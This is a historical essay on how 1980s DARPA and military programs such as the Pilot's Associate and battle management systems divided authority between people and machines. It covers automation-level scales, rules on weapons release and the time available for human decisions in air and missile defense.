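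John Cushman, a retired Army lieutenant general, raised a related difficulty in the Defense Science Board report. Expert systems had worked in fields such as medicine, where specialists had long practical experience to pass on. In modern combined land, sea and air warfare, Cushman wrote, "there are no real experts because there has been no experience". He proposed realistic simulations in which officers could become experts without a war. Programmers could then turn the officers' knowledge into rules. That might work quite well for procedures, but it is somewhat circular for forecasts of combat, since the officers would have learned what wins battles from another simulation.

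Ranking the options also involves value judgments. Suppose the simulation forecasts that an immediate strike would sink four enemy ships and lose two friendly ones, while waiting would sink one enemy ship and lose none. If the program counts a friendly ship lost as equal to an enemy ship sunk, the strike scores 4 − 2 = 2 and waiting scores 1, so the strike ranks higher. If each friendly ship counts double, the strike scores 4 − 4 = 0 and waiting ranks higher. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so the advice depends on whoever set the weight, perhaps a programmer years earlier.

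DARPA listed the rules of engagement among the criteria for this ranking, along with protecting friendly forces and damaging the enemy. That is odd, because rules of engagement are orders. A program could exclude any attack that would break the rules, or it could deduct points for breaking them and still recommend the attack if the expected damage to the enemy was large enough. DARPA did not say which it intended. Its timeline for the carrier system, in Appendix I, includes rules of engagement in the specialist knowledge that the software would need.

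Errors could also build up from step to step. If the picture, the reading of intentions, the list of options and the forecast were each sound 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, all four would be sound only about 81% of the time. But an early error would probably affect every later step. If the system mistook four merchant ships for destroyers, it would attribute hostile intentions to them, suggest ways to fight them and forecast a battle. These results would be consistent with each other, and a commander might take that as confirmation even though they all rested on the same mistake.

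Commanders in 1983 already relied on large staffs, which, as DARPA pointed out, gathered the information, developed and compared courses of action, and wrote the plans. An admiral who accepted a staff's recommendation was also relying on things that nobody could check personally in the time available. The fair comparison is therefore between a machine and a staff. Staff members can all be wrong together, but they have different sources and can contradict each other in front of the commander. The battle management system would give the commander another opinion if it worked alongside the staff, but would remove the check that these disagreements provide if it replaced most of the staff, as Robert Everett wanted.

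After each phase of the engagement, the system would modify its own rules based on the results. DARPA did not say who would approve the changes. A commander who had learned when to distrust the system might have to relearn it within the same day.

### How accurately the critics quoted the plan

Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman quoted the plan repeatedly in the 1985 article that Computers and People reprinted. Most of their short quotations are accurate, including the ones about autonomous vehicles and attack missions. Two others made DARPA's advisory systems seem more independent than DARPA had described.

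Ornstein and colleagues wrote that the Pilot's Associate would handle tasks requiring the "ability to accept high-level goal statements or task descriptions", but DARPA had used those words about autonomous vehicles and other autonomous systems, three pages before it discussed the cockpit. The difference matters because a machine that accepts a goal and works out how to reach it has much more discretion than one that handles a pilot's chores. The critics also left out DARPA's statement that the system would complement pilots, not replace them.

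The other concerns battle management. The critics quoted DARPA's list of what the system would do, but ended the sentence at "explaining the supporting rationale". In DARPA's full sentence, the system would explain its evaluations "to the decision maker" and then develop a plan for the option that the decision maker had selected. The cut left out the decision maker, so a reader of the article could not have known that DARPA had said a person would choose.

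The critics' longer quotation from DARPA about the pace of war has smaller faults. DARPA wrote that leaders would keep using computers for routine tasks but would "often be forced to rely solely on their people" in unpredictable situations. The critics replaced the part about routine tasks and the word "often" with an ellipsis. They also ended the quotation with a sentence from two pages later, where DARPA was discussing overloaded crews in aircraft, tanks and ships. These changes make DARPA's reasoning look tidier and more absolute, but they do not reverse it.

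Nothing in the article shows that the critics who wrote it meant to mislead. But its two serious errors concern the systems that DARPA had presented as advisers, where the critics most needed evidence for their claim that people would be replaced. Their argument about vehicles did not depend on either error.

### Missile defense: a forecast or a proposal

The critics' strongest quotation concerns nuclear missiles. Ornstein and colleagues wrote that DARPA intended reliance on automatic systems "to include the control of strategic weapons", and as evidence they quoted a passage in which DARPA expected missile defense to need "almost complete reliance" on automation.

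The passage comes from a chapter called "The Military Challenge", in which DARPA explained why existing computers were inadequate. DARPA had just written that commanders worried about how autonomous systems would behave as peace turned into war, when the rules of engagement might change quickly. It called the projected defense against nuclear missiles "an extremely stressing example of such a case". The defense would need to react so fast that people would probably have to rely on machines almost completely, while the factors affecting the decision would be very complex and unpredictable.

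DARPA was describing a problem that would arise if the country built such a defense. None of its three projects was a missile defense, although it hoped to reuse the carrier system's technology in one. In an article about the danger of nuclear war, many readers would take "control of strategic weapons" to mean that computers would launch nuclear missiles, which DARPA had not suggested. The phrase is defensible if read literally, since a missile shield is a strategic weapon system.

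DARPA responded to the commanders' worry by asking for more capable computers. It did not propose keeping a person in control or question whether a defense that left no time for human control was a good idea. The critics were wrong to present the passage as a proposal, but they were right that DARPA treated automation as a condition to meet rather than a reason to stop.

The Defense Science Board report contains a much clearer statement in its appendix on missile defense. William Perry, who later became secretary of defense, and Duane Adams wrote there that the defense system's computers, "once enabled", must be capable of operating without human intervention. "Once enabled" describes authorization given in advance, once for the whole battle. They also suggested that a rule-based program might hold the rules for releasing weapons, so that people could change them as world tensions rose or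 fell.

In their appendix, Perry and Adams also thought that a working missile defense would not need artificial intelligence to do its main job, because engineers understood tasks such as tracking warheads and assigning weapons to them well enough to use ordinary programming, which would also be faster. They saw possible uses for artificial intelligence in situation assessment, telling warheads from decoys, and maintenance. So the most automated weapon system in these documents could have gone ahead without the machine intelligence that Strategic Computing was supposed to produce, and stopping that DARPA program would not have removed the danger that most alarmed its critics.

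### What "man in the loop" meant

The phrase "man in the loop" does not appear in the main text of DARPA's plan or of the Defense Science Board report. The plan's nearest equivalent is the statement that the carrier system would prepare its orders "once the commander selects a course of action".

That is weaker than a human in the loop, because DARPA described only the expected order of events. It did not describe a mechanism to stop the system from proceeding without approval, or say what the system would do if the commander hesitated, was out of contact or had given standing orders the night before. The commander's approval would also cover a whole course of action, which might involve dozens of attacks. DARPA did not discuss who or what would receive the orders, which would determine whether anyone approved each attack.

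The main text of the Defense Science Board report, which called computers decision aids and not weapons, is no more specific about who decides. It said the armed forces must develop the use of computers together with "the judgment and experience of those responsible for military operations". This is advice to consult officers during development, and it does not give them a veto in combat.

Leighty and Lane (1985), in *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles*, wrote that soldiers would steer robot vehicles by remote control across rough country and through difficult maneuvers "now requiring man in the control loop". The phrase referred to driving, not to a safeguard on weapons. A person was needed because the software could not yet get the vehicle around a ditch, and the Army planned to reduce the driver's work until one driver could manage several vehicles at once.

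Leighty and Lane described control of the weapons separately. The Army's Infantry School wanted a remote-controlled vehicle that could destroy tanks. In the first version, a soldier with a control box would guide the vehicle into position, find the target, aim, fire and steer the missile. The soldier would have full control of the attack. The school wanted the vehicle to eventually drive itself, with "automatic target detection and servicing". In military language, to service a target is to attack it. The phrase leaves open whether a soldier would still press a button before each shot.

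The Armor School similarly planned for robot vehicles to take general guidance from a crewed vehicle nearby. The versions it hoped to field first would need only "periodic manual inputs" to carry out a mission. The Army's list of possible robot vehicles included types for attacking tanks, for air defense and for carrying directed-energy weapons such as lasers.

These were Army wishes, not DARPA specifications. The DARPA demonstrations that Leighty and Lane listed for 1985 to 1990 were all driving tests. But the Army was the intended customer for the technology, and two of its schools had asked for armed vehicles within two years of the plan. The paper also shows why an assurance about a "man in the loop" means little unless it is clear whether he controls the driving or the firing. A soldier could be steering a vehicle whose gun fired by itself, or approving every shot from a vehicle that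 drove itself.

### A plan written to raise money

DARPA's funding request for the first five years was about $600 million in the executive summary but about $500 million in the chapter on management. DARPA listed eight factors that had guided its choice of the three military systems, including a major increase in military capability, a strong "pull" on research and the involvement of all three services. How to divide authority between people and machines was not one of the eight.

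DARPA's choices of example applications were also not final. It wrote that an underwater vehicle might prove preferable to a land vehicle, and that a land combat system might replace the naval one. It had selected the examples to convey the program's scope. The carrier example is therefore poor evidence of a settled doctrine about command.

A fundraising document can overstate or understate how much its sponsor plans to automate. Startling attack vehicles might impress officials who wanted a technological lead over the Soviet Union, and an assistant that did not replace the pilot would reassure the Air Force, which is run largely by pilots. Either kind of passage could be salesmanship, so it would be a mistake to discount only one and accept the other as DARPA's real view. The parts that set goals for contractors or tests for the finished systems deserve more weight, because DARPA would have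 to spend money on them.

The planning documents mostly suggest that the aids did not push toward automated lethal decisions. The schedule for computer vision ended with a scout. The Defense Science Board expected only demonstrations of technology, and said that operational systems would need active involvement by the Army, Navy and Air Force, which in effect left them to decide who may fire.

DARPA wanted to evaluate the military systems by the methods the services already used. For the Pilot's Associate, this meant comparing combat performance with and without it on instrumented flight ranges. This was a sensible way to find out whether the assistant helped pilots win, but DARPA did not propose to measure how often pilots noticed a bad suggestion. A pilot who obeyed every suggestion without thinking would score well as long as the suggestions were usually good.

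## How the prototypes divided authority between people and machines

DARPA's plan left open what a pilot could tell the Pilot's Associate to do in advance, and whether a commander's approval covered one attack or dozens. The systems' builders had to answer such questions in software. By then engineers commonly ranked the possible answers by how much a machine does before a person has to act.

### Levels of automation

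In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out the best-known scale for dividing authority between people and computers, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The scale has ten levels. At level 1 a person does the whole job. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. At level 10 the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone about it.

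Joe McDaniel, who worked at an Air Force medical research laboratory, proposed a different scale for combat aircraft in *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation* (1988). He thought Sheridan's levels were too narrow because they dealt only with decisions. A designer also has to choose whether the pilot or the machine does each of several other jobs: noticing a problem, analyzing it, consenting to an action, carrying it out and watching the result.

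The table lists McDaniel's eleven levels and what happens at each if the operator does nothing.

| Level | McDaniel's name | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Total automation | The function runs and needs no monitoring |
| 9 | Monitored automation | The function runs; the operator could stop it but not change it |
| 8 | Adjustable automation | The function runs; the operator could adjust it on the way |
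| 7 | Optional consent | The machine acts when a fixed delay ends |
| 6 | Consent automation | The machine waits indefinitely for a "GO" |
| 5 | Optional path automation | The machine waits for the operator to pick an option |
| 4 | Informed automation | The machine waits for the operator to supply information |
| 3 | Reprogrammable automation | The function runs; the operator could halt, modify and restart it |
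| 2 | Operator aiding | The machine shows information or suggestions and takes no other action |
| 1 | Operator amplification | The machine has no input to amplify |
| 0 | No automation | Nothing happens |

McDaniel wrote that higher levels give the machine more authority, but the level number doesn't reliably indicate whether a person must approve an action. A level 3 function runs until someone interrupts it, while a level 6 function stops and waits for approval. Level 3 would therefore be more dangerous than level 6 for a missile launch.

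The levels are also a poor guide to how much people depend on the machine. McDaniel put the space shuttle's flight control system at level 1 because it amplifies what the pilot does with the controls, but no pilot could have flown the shuttle without it. An ordinary autopilot, which a pilot can do without, is at level 8.

The level also does not depend on where the machine's suggestions come from. In McDaniel's example, a pilot sees a list of five choices, and the level is the same whether artificial intelligence on board computed them, the designer stored them in the program, or the pilot entered them before takeoff. A commander who picks from a list of attack plans therefore has the same formal authority whether the list is good or bad.

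### McDaniel's rule about weapons

McDaniel proposed sixteen rules to go with the scale. Under the third, "the decision to fire weapons cannot be totally automated", and the pilot must at least give "informed consent to enable an otherwise automated process".

McDaniel described the rules as preliminary and the views as personal, and did not endorse any program. The paper is not a Pilot's Associate document, although Air Force officers on that program worked at the same base, Wright-Patterson in Ohio. It is good evidence of what one Air Force specialist thought was proper in 1988, but not of what any contractor had to build.

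The rule follows from a view of automation as delegation. The pilot in command is legally responsible for the aircraft and delegates some authority to a machine as long as the machine performs acceptably. Anyone who delegates authority must be able to take it back at will. McDaniel thought that the pilot's authority over lethal weapons had itself been delegated and could not be delegated further.

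Several of the other rules let the pilot take authority back. The pilot must be able to override, disable or disconnect any automated function. Any manual override must always be available, and for a critical function, a single control action must be enough to activate it. If the machine acts after a delay, it must display the time remaining. It must also mark information as uncertain when its accuracy is in doubt. This matters because a pilot who mistakes a guess for a fact cannot give informed consent to a shot.

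McDaniel let silence count as permission in one situation. If a pilot seems incapacitated and does not respond to a query, an automatic function may take over, which could save an unconscious pilot's life. The rule on weapons makes no exception for a pilot who does not respond.

### One missile under three arrangements

Suppose a fighter's computer detects an aircraft 40 kilometers away, labels it hostile and readies a missile.

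At level 6 the computer displays the pending shot and waits for the pilot's consent. If the pilot does nothing, the computer does not fire, even if the other aircraft escapes or fires first. This keeps a human in the loop, and it satisfies McDaniel's rule as long as the consent is informed. McDaniel did not define "informed". If the display shows only the word "hostile" and a firing button, the pilot can consent but knows very little about the shot being approved.

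At level 7, which puts a human on the loop, the computer displays the shot with a countdown of, say, five seconds, then launches unless the pilot stops it. McDaniel estimated that a pilot who is continuously watching an automated function can intervene about one second after it goes wrong, while a pilot busy with another task needs several seconds because they must first work out what is happening. The watching pilot would therefore have about four seconds to judge the target, and the busy pilot might have none. McDaniel called this level "optional consent", but silence alone doesn't satisfy the rule, because a pilot who does not press the stop button may agree with the shot, may be looking elsewhere or may have passed out.

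Suppose that at 10:00 the pilot switches on an automatic mode in which the computer launches a missile at any aircraft that enters a chosen area and is labeled "hostile". At 10:06 such an aircraft enters, and the computer launches a missile. This is advance authorization, and the launch runs at level 9 or 10 while the mode is on.

The automatic mode satisfies the rule on one reading but not on another. The pilot consented, and that consent served to "enable an otherwise automated process", as the rule requires. The countdown would also satisfy the rule if the pilot had switched it on earlier. But McDaniel also wrote that using lethal weapons requires the operator's judgment, and nobody exercised judgment about the aircraft that arrived at 10:06. The stricter reading, on which the pilot must approve each shot, fits the rest of the paper better, although the rule's wording does not require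 it. A contractor could therefore comply with the wording and still build an autonomous weapon.

A pilot who approves a single shot can check the aircraft's speed, its height and what is flying near it, but one who approves a mode has only a description of aircraft that may appear later. A pilot who approves the mode at 10:00 cannot know that a damaged friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will cross the area at 10:06.

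The chance of a wrong launch also grows with the number of shots. Suppose the computer mislabels two friendly aircraft in every hundred targets, with independent errors, and the pilot authorizes ten launches with one switch. The chance of at least one wrong launch is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If the pilot approves each shot separately and catches half of the wrong labels, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If the pilot approves every shot, it stays at 18%. Separate approval therefore reduces the risk only to the extent that people catch errors, which later experiments on reliance tried to measure. By then, the choice between approving each shot and approving a mode was a practical one, because the Navy's Aegis air defense system had operating modes of both kinds.

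Crews can also lose track of which mode is on. McDaniel described a B-1A bomber that crashed after its pilot forgot that the fuel-transfer system, which normally balanced the aircraft automatically, was in manual mode. The cockpit gave too little warning. The aircraft stalled when its wings swung forward, and the crash killed one crew member. Another automatic system had hidden the worsening handling until recovery was impossible. A pilot could make the opposite mistake with a missile, believing its automatic mode was off when it was on, and the likely victim would be someone else.

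Engineers knew that the technical differences between these arrangements were small. In a paper on computer aids for combat pilots, W. G. Semple of British Aerospace wrote that an adviser differs from a decider in degree, and that a decider differs from a controller only in whether "the necessary wiring and hydraulics are present". The paper appeared in *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems* (1991), the proceedings of a conference held by AGARD, a NATO research group. Semple added that a pilot with no time to question the advice has to accept or reject it whole. In that situation, a pilot using a level 6 system has a veto but little chance to use it well.

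### How the Pilot's Associate worked out what the pilot wanted

DARPA and the Air Force paid two industrial teams, led by Lockheed and McDonnell, to build separate versions of the Pilot's Associate for single-seat fighters. *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) puts the contracts at about $40 million each. Christopher Miller had worked on such systems for 17 years, so that part of the paper is as much a participant's recollection as a history.

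*Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes a system with two assessment subsystems, two planning subsystems, and an interface to the pilot. One assessment subsystem monitored the situation outside the aircraft, and the other monitored the state of the aircraft itself. The planning subsystems dealt with the overall mission and with tactics.

The software needed the pilot's intentions to give useful advice, but a pilot under attack has no time to type them in. According to Miller and Dorneich, the designers had the software infer them from the mission plan and the aircraft's capabilities. The McDonnell version compared the pilot's actions in the cockpit with the tasks it had listed as active. It selected displays for those tasks if the actions matched, and treated a mismatch as a sign that the plan might need to change.

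Inferring a pilot's intent from the pilot's actions saves the pilot work when the inference is right, but actions are often ambiguous. A pilot who turns sharply away from a target may be dodging a missile before coming back, or may have given up the attack. A wrong inference that only changes a display delays the pilot briefly, but if the pilot has authorized certain actions during an attack, software that wrongly infers the attack is still on could trigger one of them.

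Carl Lizza, Sheila Banks and Michael Whelan, three Air Force officers, described the McDonnell prototype in a conference paper in the 1991 AGARD volume. In a simulated mission scheduled for February 1989, an attack aircraft flew 200 feet above the ground at 450 knots. The Associate first set up the weapons and sensors for crossing into enemy territory. When an unknown missile site appeared, it planned a new route around it. After a data-link message redirected the pilot to attack a column of tanks, the Associate planned a low route behind hills. As the aircraft approached the tanks, the Associate selected the radar, then an infrared sensor, then the sensor on the Maverick missile.

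People outside the aircraft therefore chose the target, and the machine planned the route and prepared the attack. Lizza and colleagues then described what happened "immediately following weapons launch", without saying who released the missile. They were writing for aviation engineers and may have thought it obvious that the pilot did. The omission is still striking, because the charge that these aids pushed toward automated lethal decisions depends on who released the weapon.

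For the next demonstration, in October 1990, McDonnell's engineers organized the software around a network of tasks. Activating a task started small programs that checked its progress, determined what information the pilot needed, and carried out any actions "authorized for automation". Lizza and colleagues did not list those actions. The prototype could also propose ways to counter an enemy missile site, usually a series of maneuvers with jamming or decoys added at suitable points.

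After the talk, a French participant asked about the pilot's creativity. The answer was that the program's overriding philosophy was "the pilot is in charge". The Associate should support the pilot without getting in the way, and if it lost track of what the pilot was doing, it should stay quiet until it had caught up. This rule is sensible, but it depends on the software detecting that it has lost track. If the software misread the pilot with high confidence, the rule would not make it go quiet.

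In an October 1985 talk, John Retelle of DARPA and Michael Kaul of the BDM Corporation compared the Pilot's Associate to a crew of specialists. They said it would assist the pilot "rather than act in his place". But they also said the pilot might need a tactical solution so fast that the operations would be "probably partially or fully automated". Those tactics included whether to attack or evade and which of two incoming missiles to avoid first. The talk appears in the Transportation Research Board's *Artificial Intelligence and the Air Traffic Control System* (1986).

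Retelle and Kaul group avoiding a missile with attacking an aircraft, although a mistaken attack is far more serious than an unnecessary turn. Their remark shows that program staff were willing to consider automation in the part of the system closest to the use of weapons, but it was not a specification, and they made it before the program had started building anything.

They also raised a problem unrelated to firing weapons. Suppose the engine is on fire, several unknown radars are tracking the aircraft, a controller is asking for a change of course and two missiles are approaching. Each expert system has an urgent message. "Who gets to the pilot first?" they asked. The rule for ordering these messages determines what the pilot thinks about next, and the pilot can hardly override a warning that has not yet been delivered.

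### Permissions and "even weapons subsystems"

Miller and Dorneich explain that developers chose the word "associate" because they wanted something between a drone that only obeys and a coach that instructs. An associate would share the pilot's goals and have some authority to initiate actions, or even to interrupt the pilot. Its actions were to serve those goals and, "whenever feasible", to have the pilot's authorization.

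The pilot could give that authorization during the mission, just before an action, or before the flight. According to Miller and Dorneich, pilots generally, but not always, gave it on the ground before the mission by approving specific kinds of behavior or a level of autonomy. In a later Army helicopter program, for instance, a crew could tell the system in flight that they did not intend to attack and that it should stop helping them attack.

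It makes sense to settle permissions on the ground, where the pilot has time to read a list, ask questions and refuse. A request for consent in the middle of a fight adds to the workload that the Associate was supposed to reduce. But on the ground the pilot knows less about what will happen. Most Pilot's Associate permissions were therefore consent to a mode, and McDaniel's rule does not clearly allow or forbid that kind of consent for weapons.

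Miller and Dorneich say that associate systems could act on communications, sensors, flight and "even weapons subsystems", and did so if the operator permitted it. This is the most direct statement in the literature on the Associate that such software acted on weapons subsystems, but it comes in a part of their paper that they label as opinion, and it covers associate systems in general, including the later helicopter program. Acting on a weapons subsystem can also mean many things short of firing, such as choosing a missile, switching on its sensor or setting up a display for aiming. The Associate in the 1989 simulation did some of these. The statement doesn't establish that any Pilot's Associate prototype fired a weapon, even a simulated one, without the pilot's approval.

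The Pilot's Associate carried out actions within its permissions as well as recommending them, which counts against the view that it was purely a decision aid. Because its designers had already built the link from recommendation to action, what a pilot could add to the list of permissions depended partly on policy and settings.

British engineers arrived at a similar design. In AGARD's *Combat Automation for Airborne Weapon Systems* (1993), Harvey Pipe of GEC Sensors described a "mission management aid" for future fighters in which the pilot remains the ultimate decision maker and can delegate tasks. Pipe also proposed a "reflex" function for emergencies, which could, for example, start "defence/attack actions" automatically. He apparently saw no conflict between this function and the pilot's authority, and there is none if the reflex is treated as a delegated task that the pilot can switch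 off.

### Why pilots kept control

Pilots stayed in charge partly because of the official philosophy and partly because they would not have used the system otherwise. Miller and Dorneich recall that most of these programs struggled with "conservative, mistrusting" pilots and changed their designs to suit them. In realistic settings, operators were often unwilling to use an associate unless they could at least override it. Developers also felt morally obliged to give pilots the final say over what their aircraft did if pilots were to answer for it.

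McDaniel reported that pilots had learned to check automated systems constantly and to resist aircraft with totally automated critical functions, because faulty sensors and mistyped data had caused so many accidents. Designers wanted the pilot to manage systems while the computer flew, but pilots rejected this because the computer could not yet fly as well or as reliably as they could.

Automation often failed to save people's attention as promised, too. McDaniel gives the example of equipment that automatically flew an aircraft low and fast over hills. It could not detect towers or wires, so it was useful only in clear daylight, with the pilot looking out for them. If it failed while the pilot was doing something else, the aircraft might crash in the few seconds the pilot needed to recover. The pilot therefore had to watch it constantly and was no freer to think about anything else. Robert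 Cooper promised Congress that machines would free people for larger questions, but they can do so only if people can safely stop watching them.

Edward Gliatti of the Air Force, who wrote the evaluation of the 1991 AGARD conference, concluded that such aids would have to be introduced gradually to win pilots' confidence. Pilots were therefore an effective check on the designers, because they would not have used an aid they could not override.

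Pilots' resistance was only a partial check on automation. They got the right to override the machine and to choose its permissions, but this still allowed automatic actions that nobody reviewed at the time. They also resisted in large part because they were on board. Miller and Dorneich note that a pilot who makes an error can die immediately. A robot vehicle's operator or a staff officer at headquarters has much less to fear from a computer's bad decision. If pilots object to automation because it fails, their objections should weaken as it becomes more reliable. McDaniel objected to automated firing on principle, but nothing in McDaniel's account suggests that the pilots did.

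### The battle managers and the land vehicle

The Army and the Navy each had a battle management program. In the talk for the Transportation Research Board, Retelle said the Army's program, AirLand Battle Management, was an attempt to organize the information available to a battlefield commander. Part of the Navy's program was for the Pacific Fleet's command center in Hawaii.

Two expert systems for that command center, FRESH and CASES, advised a headquarters staff. FRESH, the Force Requirements Expert System, was meant to flag changes in the readiness of the fleet's ships and recommend how to reassign them. CASES, the Capabilities Assessment Expert System, was meant to compare the strength of American and opposing forces. If a destroyer broke down and FRESH suggested a replacement, an officer could accept the suggestion or choose a different ship. This is level 2 on McDaniel's scale, and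 the resulting order to sail was many steps away from the launch of a missile.

None of these roles required a connection to a weapon. The descriptions are brief, however, and omit many details that the cockpit papers include, such as whether the software could send an order by itself once a commander had approved a plan. Software that controlled no weapons could still have serious consequences, because a bad estimate of the enemy's strength could lead a commander to send a whole task force into battle.

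The land vehicle had much more independence than the battle managers, but only in driving. In the design Leighty and Lane described, a person would set the mission and its limits. The vehicle would break the mission into smaller goals, plan a route and start driving. If it met an obstacle, it would search for a way around, and if that failed, it would plan a new route. If no route was acceptable, it would request help from the operator.

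The vehicle that drove in 1985 was simpler. A test conductor gave it a script for following a road and could stop it with a dead-man switch if it went out of control. Its subsystems covered sensing, perception, reasoning, steering, maps, the vehicle itself and communication with a person. None of them was a weapon, so the question of permission to fire did not arise.

The Army was preparing to add the weapons that DARPA had left out. Its planners wanted robot vehicles with interchangeable "mission modules", such as sensors, a mechanical arm, a cannon or a missile launcher. An Army research center was already studying a robotic weapon station with a large-caliber cannon and had worked out several ways to control its fire. Leighty and Lane wanted a common computer design that could accept different modules without restructuring. Such a design would let engineers arm a scout vehicle without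 rebuilding the part that drove it, but the weapon module would still need its own rule about whether a person or the machine fired it.

For demonstrations in 1989 and 1990, the Army planned to have one driver and one commander, who would also serve as the mission specialist, handle a platoon of robot vehicles in attack and defense. If the platoon had four vehicles that needed equal attention, the commander could give each one a quarter of the time. While the commander studied one vehicle, the other three might be waiting for approval under level 6, but would be counting down under level 7. An army that wanted to use all four in combat would have a strong reason to prefer level 7.

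### What simulators left untested

All the McDonnell demonstrations took place in simulators. The first major one, in June 1988, took about two hours to compute one minute of flight, and only one of the six planned parts of the mission ran on fully integrated software. The 1989 version ran in real time in a full cockpit, inside a 40-foot dome with projected scenery. But engineers had prepared its maps of dangerous areas beforehand, and Lizza, Banks and Whelan warned against taking its speed at face value. They wrote that even in 1990 the prototype lacked the depth of a robust system.

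The 1990 design included functions to assess what the pilot was aware of and to monitor the pilot's errors, but the engineers did not implement them for the demonstration. The prototype could select the display a task required, but it could not detect whether the pilot had taken in the information before giving consent.

Time pressure made this more serious. McDonnell's engineers built a separate prototype that gave the best response it could find when there was enough time and an acceptable one when there was not. This is a good way to keep the machine from being late, but it means the pilot gets rougher advice when there is least time to check it. McDaniel's rule about marking uncertain information would help only if the pilot had time to notice the mark.

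A pilot in a simulator dome also knows that the missiles are not real. Fear might make the pilot of a real aircraft seize on the first suggestion or ignore the machine, and no one can predict which from a design rule. The crews in McDaniel's own examples of people supervising automation were not under fire. In one, an airliner on autopilot descended into a Florida swamp while its crew was dealing with a faulty light bulb. The three people in the cockpit could override the autopilot, and any of them could have kept watching the instruments, but none did.

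Irving Statler of NASA made a broader complaint about testing in his evaluation of the 1992 conference recorded in the second AGARD volume. Statler, who admitted a bias toward designs built around the human role, wrote that validation experiments too often show only that the technology can do its job, when they should also determine whether the pilot could do his if he had to.

One of the systems at that conference flew an aircraft low and fast over unknown ground and controlled a curving bombing run, during which the aircraft might never point at its target. An audience member asked how the pilot could stay aware enough of the situation to handle the unexpected, which was the reason for having a pilot aboard. The speaker replied that this had not been a problem during the evaluations. That answer is reassuring only if the evaluations included runs in which something went wrong and the pilot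 had to take over.

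## How much time was left for a human decision

A pilot or commander who may overrule a machine still needs time to do it. The time available is a simple subtraction:

> time to judge = time until action is too late − time to detect − time to communicate − time to execute

Detection lasts until the threat appears on a screen. Communication covers getting the report to the person who decides and the order back to the weapon. Execution runs from the order until the weapon takes effect. If an enemy missile will hit in 60 seconds, and these steps take 20, 5 and 15 seconds, a person has 20 seconds left to think.

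That result is an upper limit, since the person may spend part of it finding the right display.

### A ship and a fighter

The Navy's Aegis air defense system had to react to some threats within 15 seconds of detecting them, according to *SDI* (1988), a missile defense study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office that served Congress. If, for example, the ship needed four seconds to confirm the radar track and show it to an officer, and three more to launch a missile, the officer would have eight seconds to decide. A distracted officer, like McDaniel's busy pilot, might need several of those seconds to work out what was happening. In its highest alert mode, Aegis reacted completely automatically.

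Lack of time is a good argument for automatic fire against missiles, but a much weaker one for automatic fire against aircraft. An aircraft that the radar picks up 60 kilometers away, flying at 450 knots, takes almost three minutes to come within 20 kilometers. A captain who switches to an automatic mode because of missiles also gives up those three minutes if the mode covers aircraft. The crew of the American cruiser Vincennes had minutes to decide before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

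How long a fighter pilot has to decide whether to fire depends mostly on how far away the other aircraft is when the radar finds it. Two aircraft flying straight at each other at 450 knots, the speed in McDonnell's 1989 simulation, close at about 460 meters a second. If the radar finds the other aircraft at 40 kilometers and the pilot has to fire before it comes within 15, there are 54 seconds in between. Allowing five seconds for the computer to identify the target and three to release a missile, the pilot has 46 seconds to decide. If the radar finds the other aircraft at 20 kilometers, the pilot has about 3.

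An aid that cut the identification time from five seconds to one would give the pilot four more seconds. A radar with ten kilometers more range would give about 22. At least on these assumptions, improving the radar was therefore a more promising way to give a pilot more time in a dogfight than improving the computer's reasoning.

The pilot can also turn away, which a ship under missile attack cannot usefully do. If both aircraft fly at the same speed, the gap stops closing and the pilot has more time to decide, but loses the shot. The pilot can turn without being certain who the other aircraft is, because turning away from a friend does no harm. Pilots had the least time for the decision to attack, but they could sometimes postpone it.

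### Soviet missiles with their engines burning

The critics' strongest figures came from missile defense. During the *boost phase*, the first few minutes of flight, a long-range missile burns with a bright flame and still carries all its warheads, so a single hit can destroy as many as ten. The Strategic Defense Initiative planned to attack missiles at this stage with rockets fired from satellites.

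The Christian Science Monitor's *People in the 'star wars' cockpit* reported in January 1988 on an official timeline in which the interceptors would launch about 58 seconds after the Soviet missiles left their silos. American sensors would take about 30 seconds to register the attack. A commander would then have 28 seconds to decide whether to switch the defense on, and that time also had to cover any communication.

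*Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter 1984), a background paper for the same congressional office, gave different burn times for different missiles. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, burned for five minutes and the American MX for three. A small missile designed to get through a space defense could burn out in 50 seconds. The table combines these times with the newspaper's figures of 30 seconds for detection and two minutes for an interceptor's flight, and with a travel time of zero for a laser.

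| Missile under attack | Burn time | Left for communication and judgment, rocket interceptor | Left for communication and judgment, laser |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 | 300 s | 150 s | 270 s |
| MX type | 180 s | 30 s | 150 s |
| Fast-burning type | 50 s | −100 s | 20 s |

The official 28 seconds nearly matches the second row, which suggests the planners had in mind a future Soviet missile like the MX. Against the SS-18s that the Soviet Union already had, a commander would have had two and a half minutes to decide. The negative number means an interceptor would arrive too late even if the decision took no time, so handing the decision to a computer would not help.

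The laser column overstates the time left for a decision. A laser attacks missiles one at a time, so a satellite that needs one second for each of 100 targets has to start 100 seconds before the engines stop. Some beams also cannot penetrate the atmosphere, where a fast-burning missile would spend nearly all its powered flight.

Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who directed the Strategic Defense Initiative, was more optimistic. He wrote to Senator Dale Bumpers that the defense would lose little if the decision came between 40 and 100 seconds after launch. Detection would take 30 of those seconds, leaving 10 to 70 for the decision. But an interceptor that left at 100 seconds and flew for two minutes would arrive 220 seconds after launch, before an SS-18's engines stopped but 40 seconds after those of an MX-type missile did. Abrahamson may have been counting on hitting the part of the missile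 that releases the warheads after the engines stop.

One proposal left no time for a decision after an attack began. In 1982 High Frontier, a private group that promoted space defenses, published an example in which the interceptor launched 53 seconds before its target. Carter pointed out that the group had not explained how anyone would know in advance when the Soviets would launch.

### The Senate hearing of April 1984

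In April 1984, Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee with Abrahamson and George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser. The three officials acknowledged that a space laser meant to hit missiles in their boost phase would have to fire on extremely short notice, possibly leaving no time for a decision in the White House, and that a computer might have to decide instead. Ornstein and colleagues quoted the *Los Angeles Times* account of the hearing in the article that *Computers and People* reprinted.

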